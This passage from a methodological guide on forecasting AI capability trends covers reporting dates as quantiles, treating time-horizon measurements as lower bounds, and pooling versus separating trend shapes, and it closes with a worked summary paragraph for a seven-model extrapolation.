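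Forecasters should report dates as quantiles, along with the probability that the event never happens. If even 1% of simulated trends never reach the threshold, the mean date is infinite, but the median doesn't depend on how late the late cases are. Forecasters should also state whether the quantiles assume that the event happens, because this can shift the median by years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 and the 75% point is 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the median to about 2057.

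When a test doesn't include tasks hard enough to measure the full horizon, the forecaster should report a lower bound and treat it as a lower bound when scoring forecasts. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" refutes a forecast of 5 to 10 hours but can't confirm one of 10 to 20 hours, because the true value may be 40.

### Separate trend shapes or one pooled interval

A forecaster with several plausible trend shapes can give each a weight and pool their forecasts into one distribution. This produces a single probability for each date, which is convenient for someone who has to set a budget or price a risk. The interval then also includes the uncertainty about the trend's shape, so readers won't overlook it.

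The weights can dominate the result, though. In the seven-model example, suppose the forecaster pools the straight line with the two curves described earlier, which speed up or slow down by one standard error. Three years after the newest model, the pooled range depends on how much weight each of the two curves gets:

| Weight on each curve | Pooled 95% range |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81 to 3,200 hours |
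| 5% | 15 to 17,000 hours |
| 25% | 6 to 46,000 hours |

The median is 512 hours in every row. We can't use the data to choose between the rows, because all three shapes fit the past almost equally well. Weather forecasters can learn such weights from thousands of past forecasts, but AI forecasters have only a few outcomes, so they set their weights mostly by judgment.

For now, it is better to show each shape separately with its own interval, and to add a pooled result only when a decision requires one. A forecaster who pools the shapes should publish the weights and show how the result changes with different ones. Separate results also suit the recommendation by Sarma and colleagues to use AI forecasts to build planning scenarios and to set observable triggers for revising them. If horizons grow faster than the exponential forecast for two years, a planner can switch to the accelerating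 forecast without first separating a pooled one into its parts.

### A model paragraph

A full report of the seven-model forecast can fit in one paragraph:

> The forecast uses the 50% time horizons of seven AI models released at half-year intervals over three years, all within the range of the tested tasks. An unweighted straight line fitted to their base-2 logarithms has a slope of 3.00 doublings a year (standard error 0.22), or one doubling every 4.0 months (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 5.0). At the midpoint of the data, the trend value is 2.7 minutes (standard error 0.22 doublings, uncorrelated with the slope). Measured horizons scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.59 doublings. If growth stays exponential, the trend will reach 512 hours three years after the newest model (95% confidence interval 81 to 3,200), and a single model measured then should have a horizon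 of 62 to 4,300 hours (95% prediction interval). The median time for the trend to reach 1,024 hours is 3.3 years after the newest model (95% interval 2.5 to 4.5). These intervals include independent measurement error and differences between models, but not shared error or later changes in the trend. A shared error that grew by one doubling over the data would change the three-year forecast by a factor of 4. Curves that fit nearly as well give three-year forecasts of about 16 hours if growth is slowing and 16,000 hours if it is speeding up. The accompanying file contains every pass and failure.

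The short version would be "AI time horizons double every four months". A reader could extend that for three years and get the same 512 hours, but could not tell that the data from the same seven models are also compatible with 16 hours or 16,000 hours.
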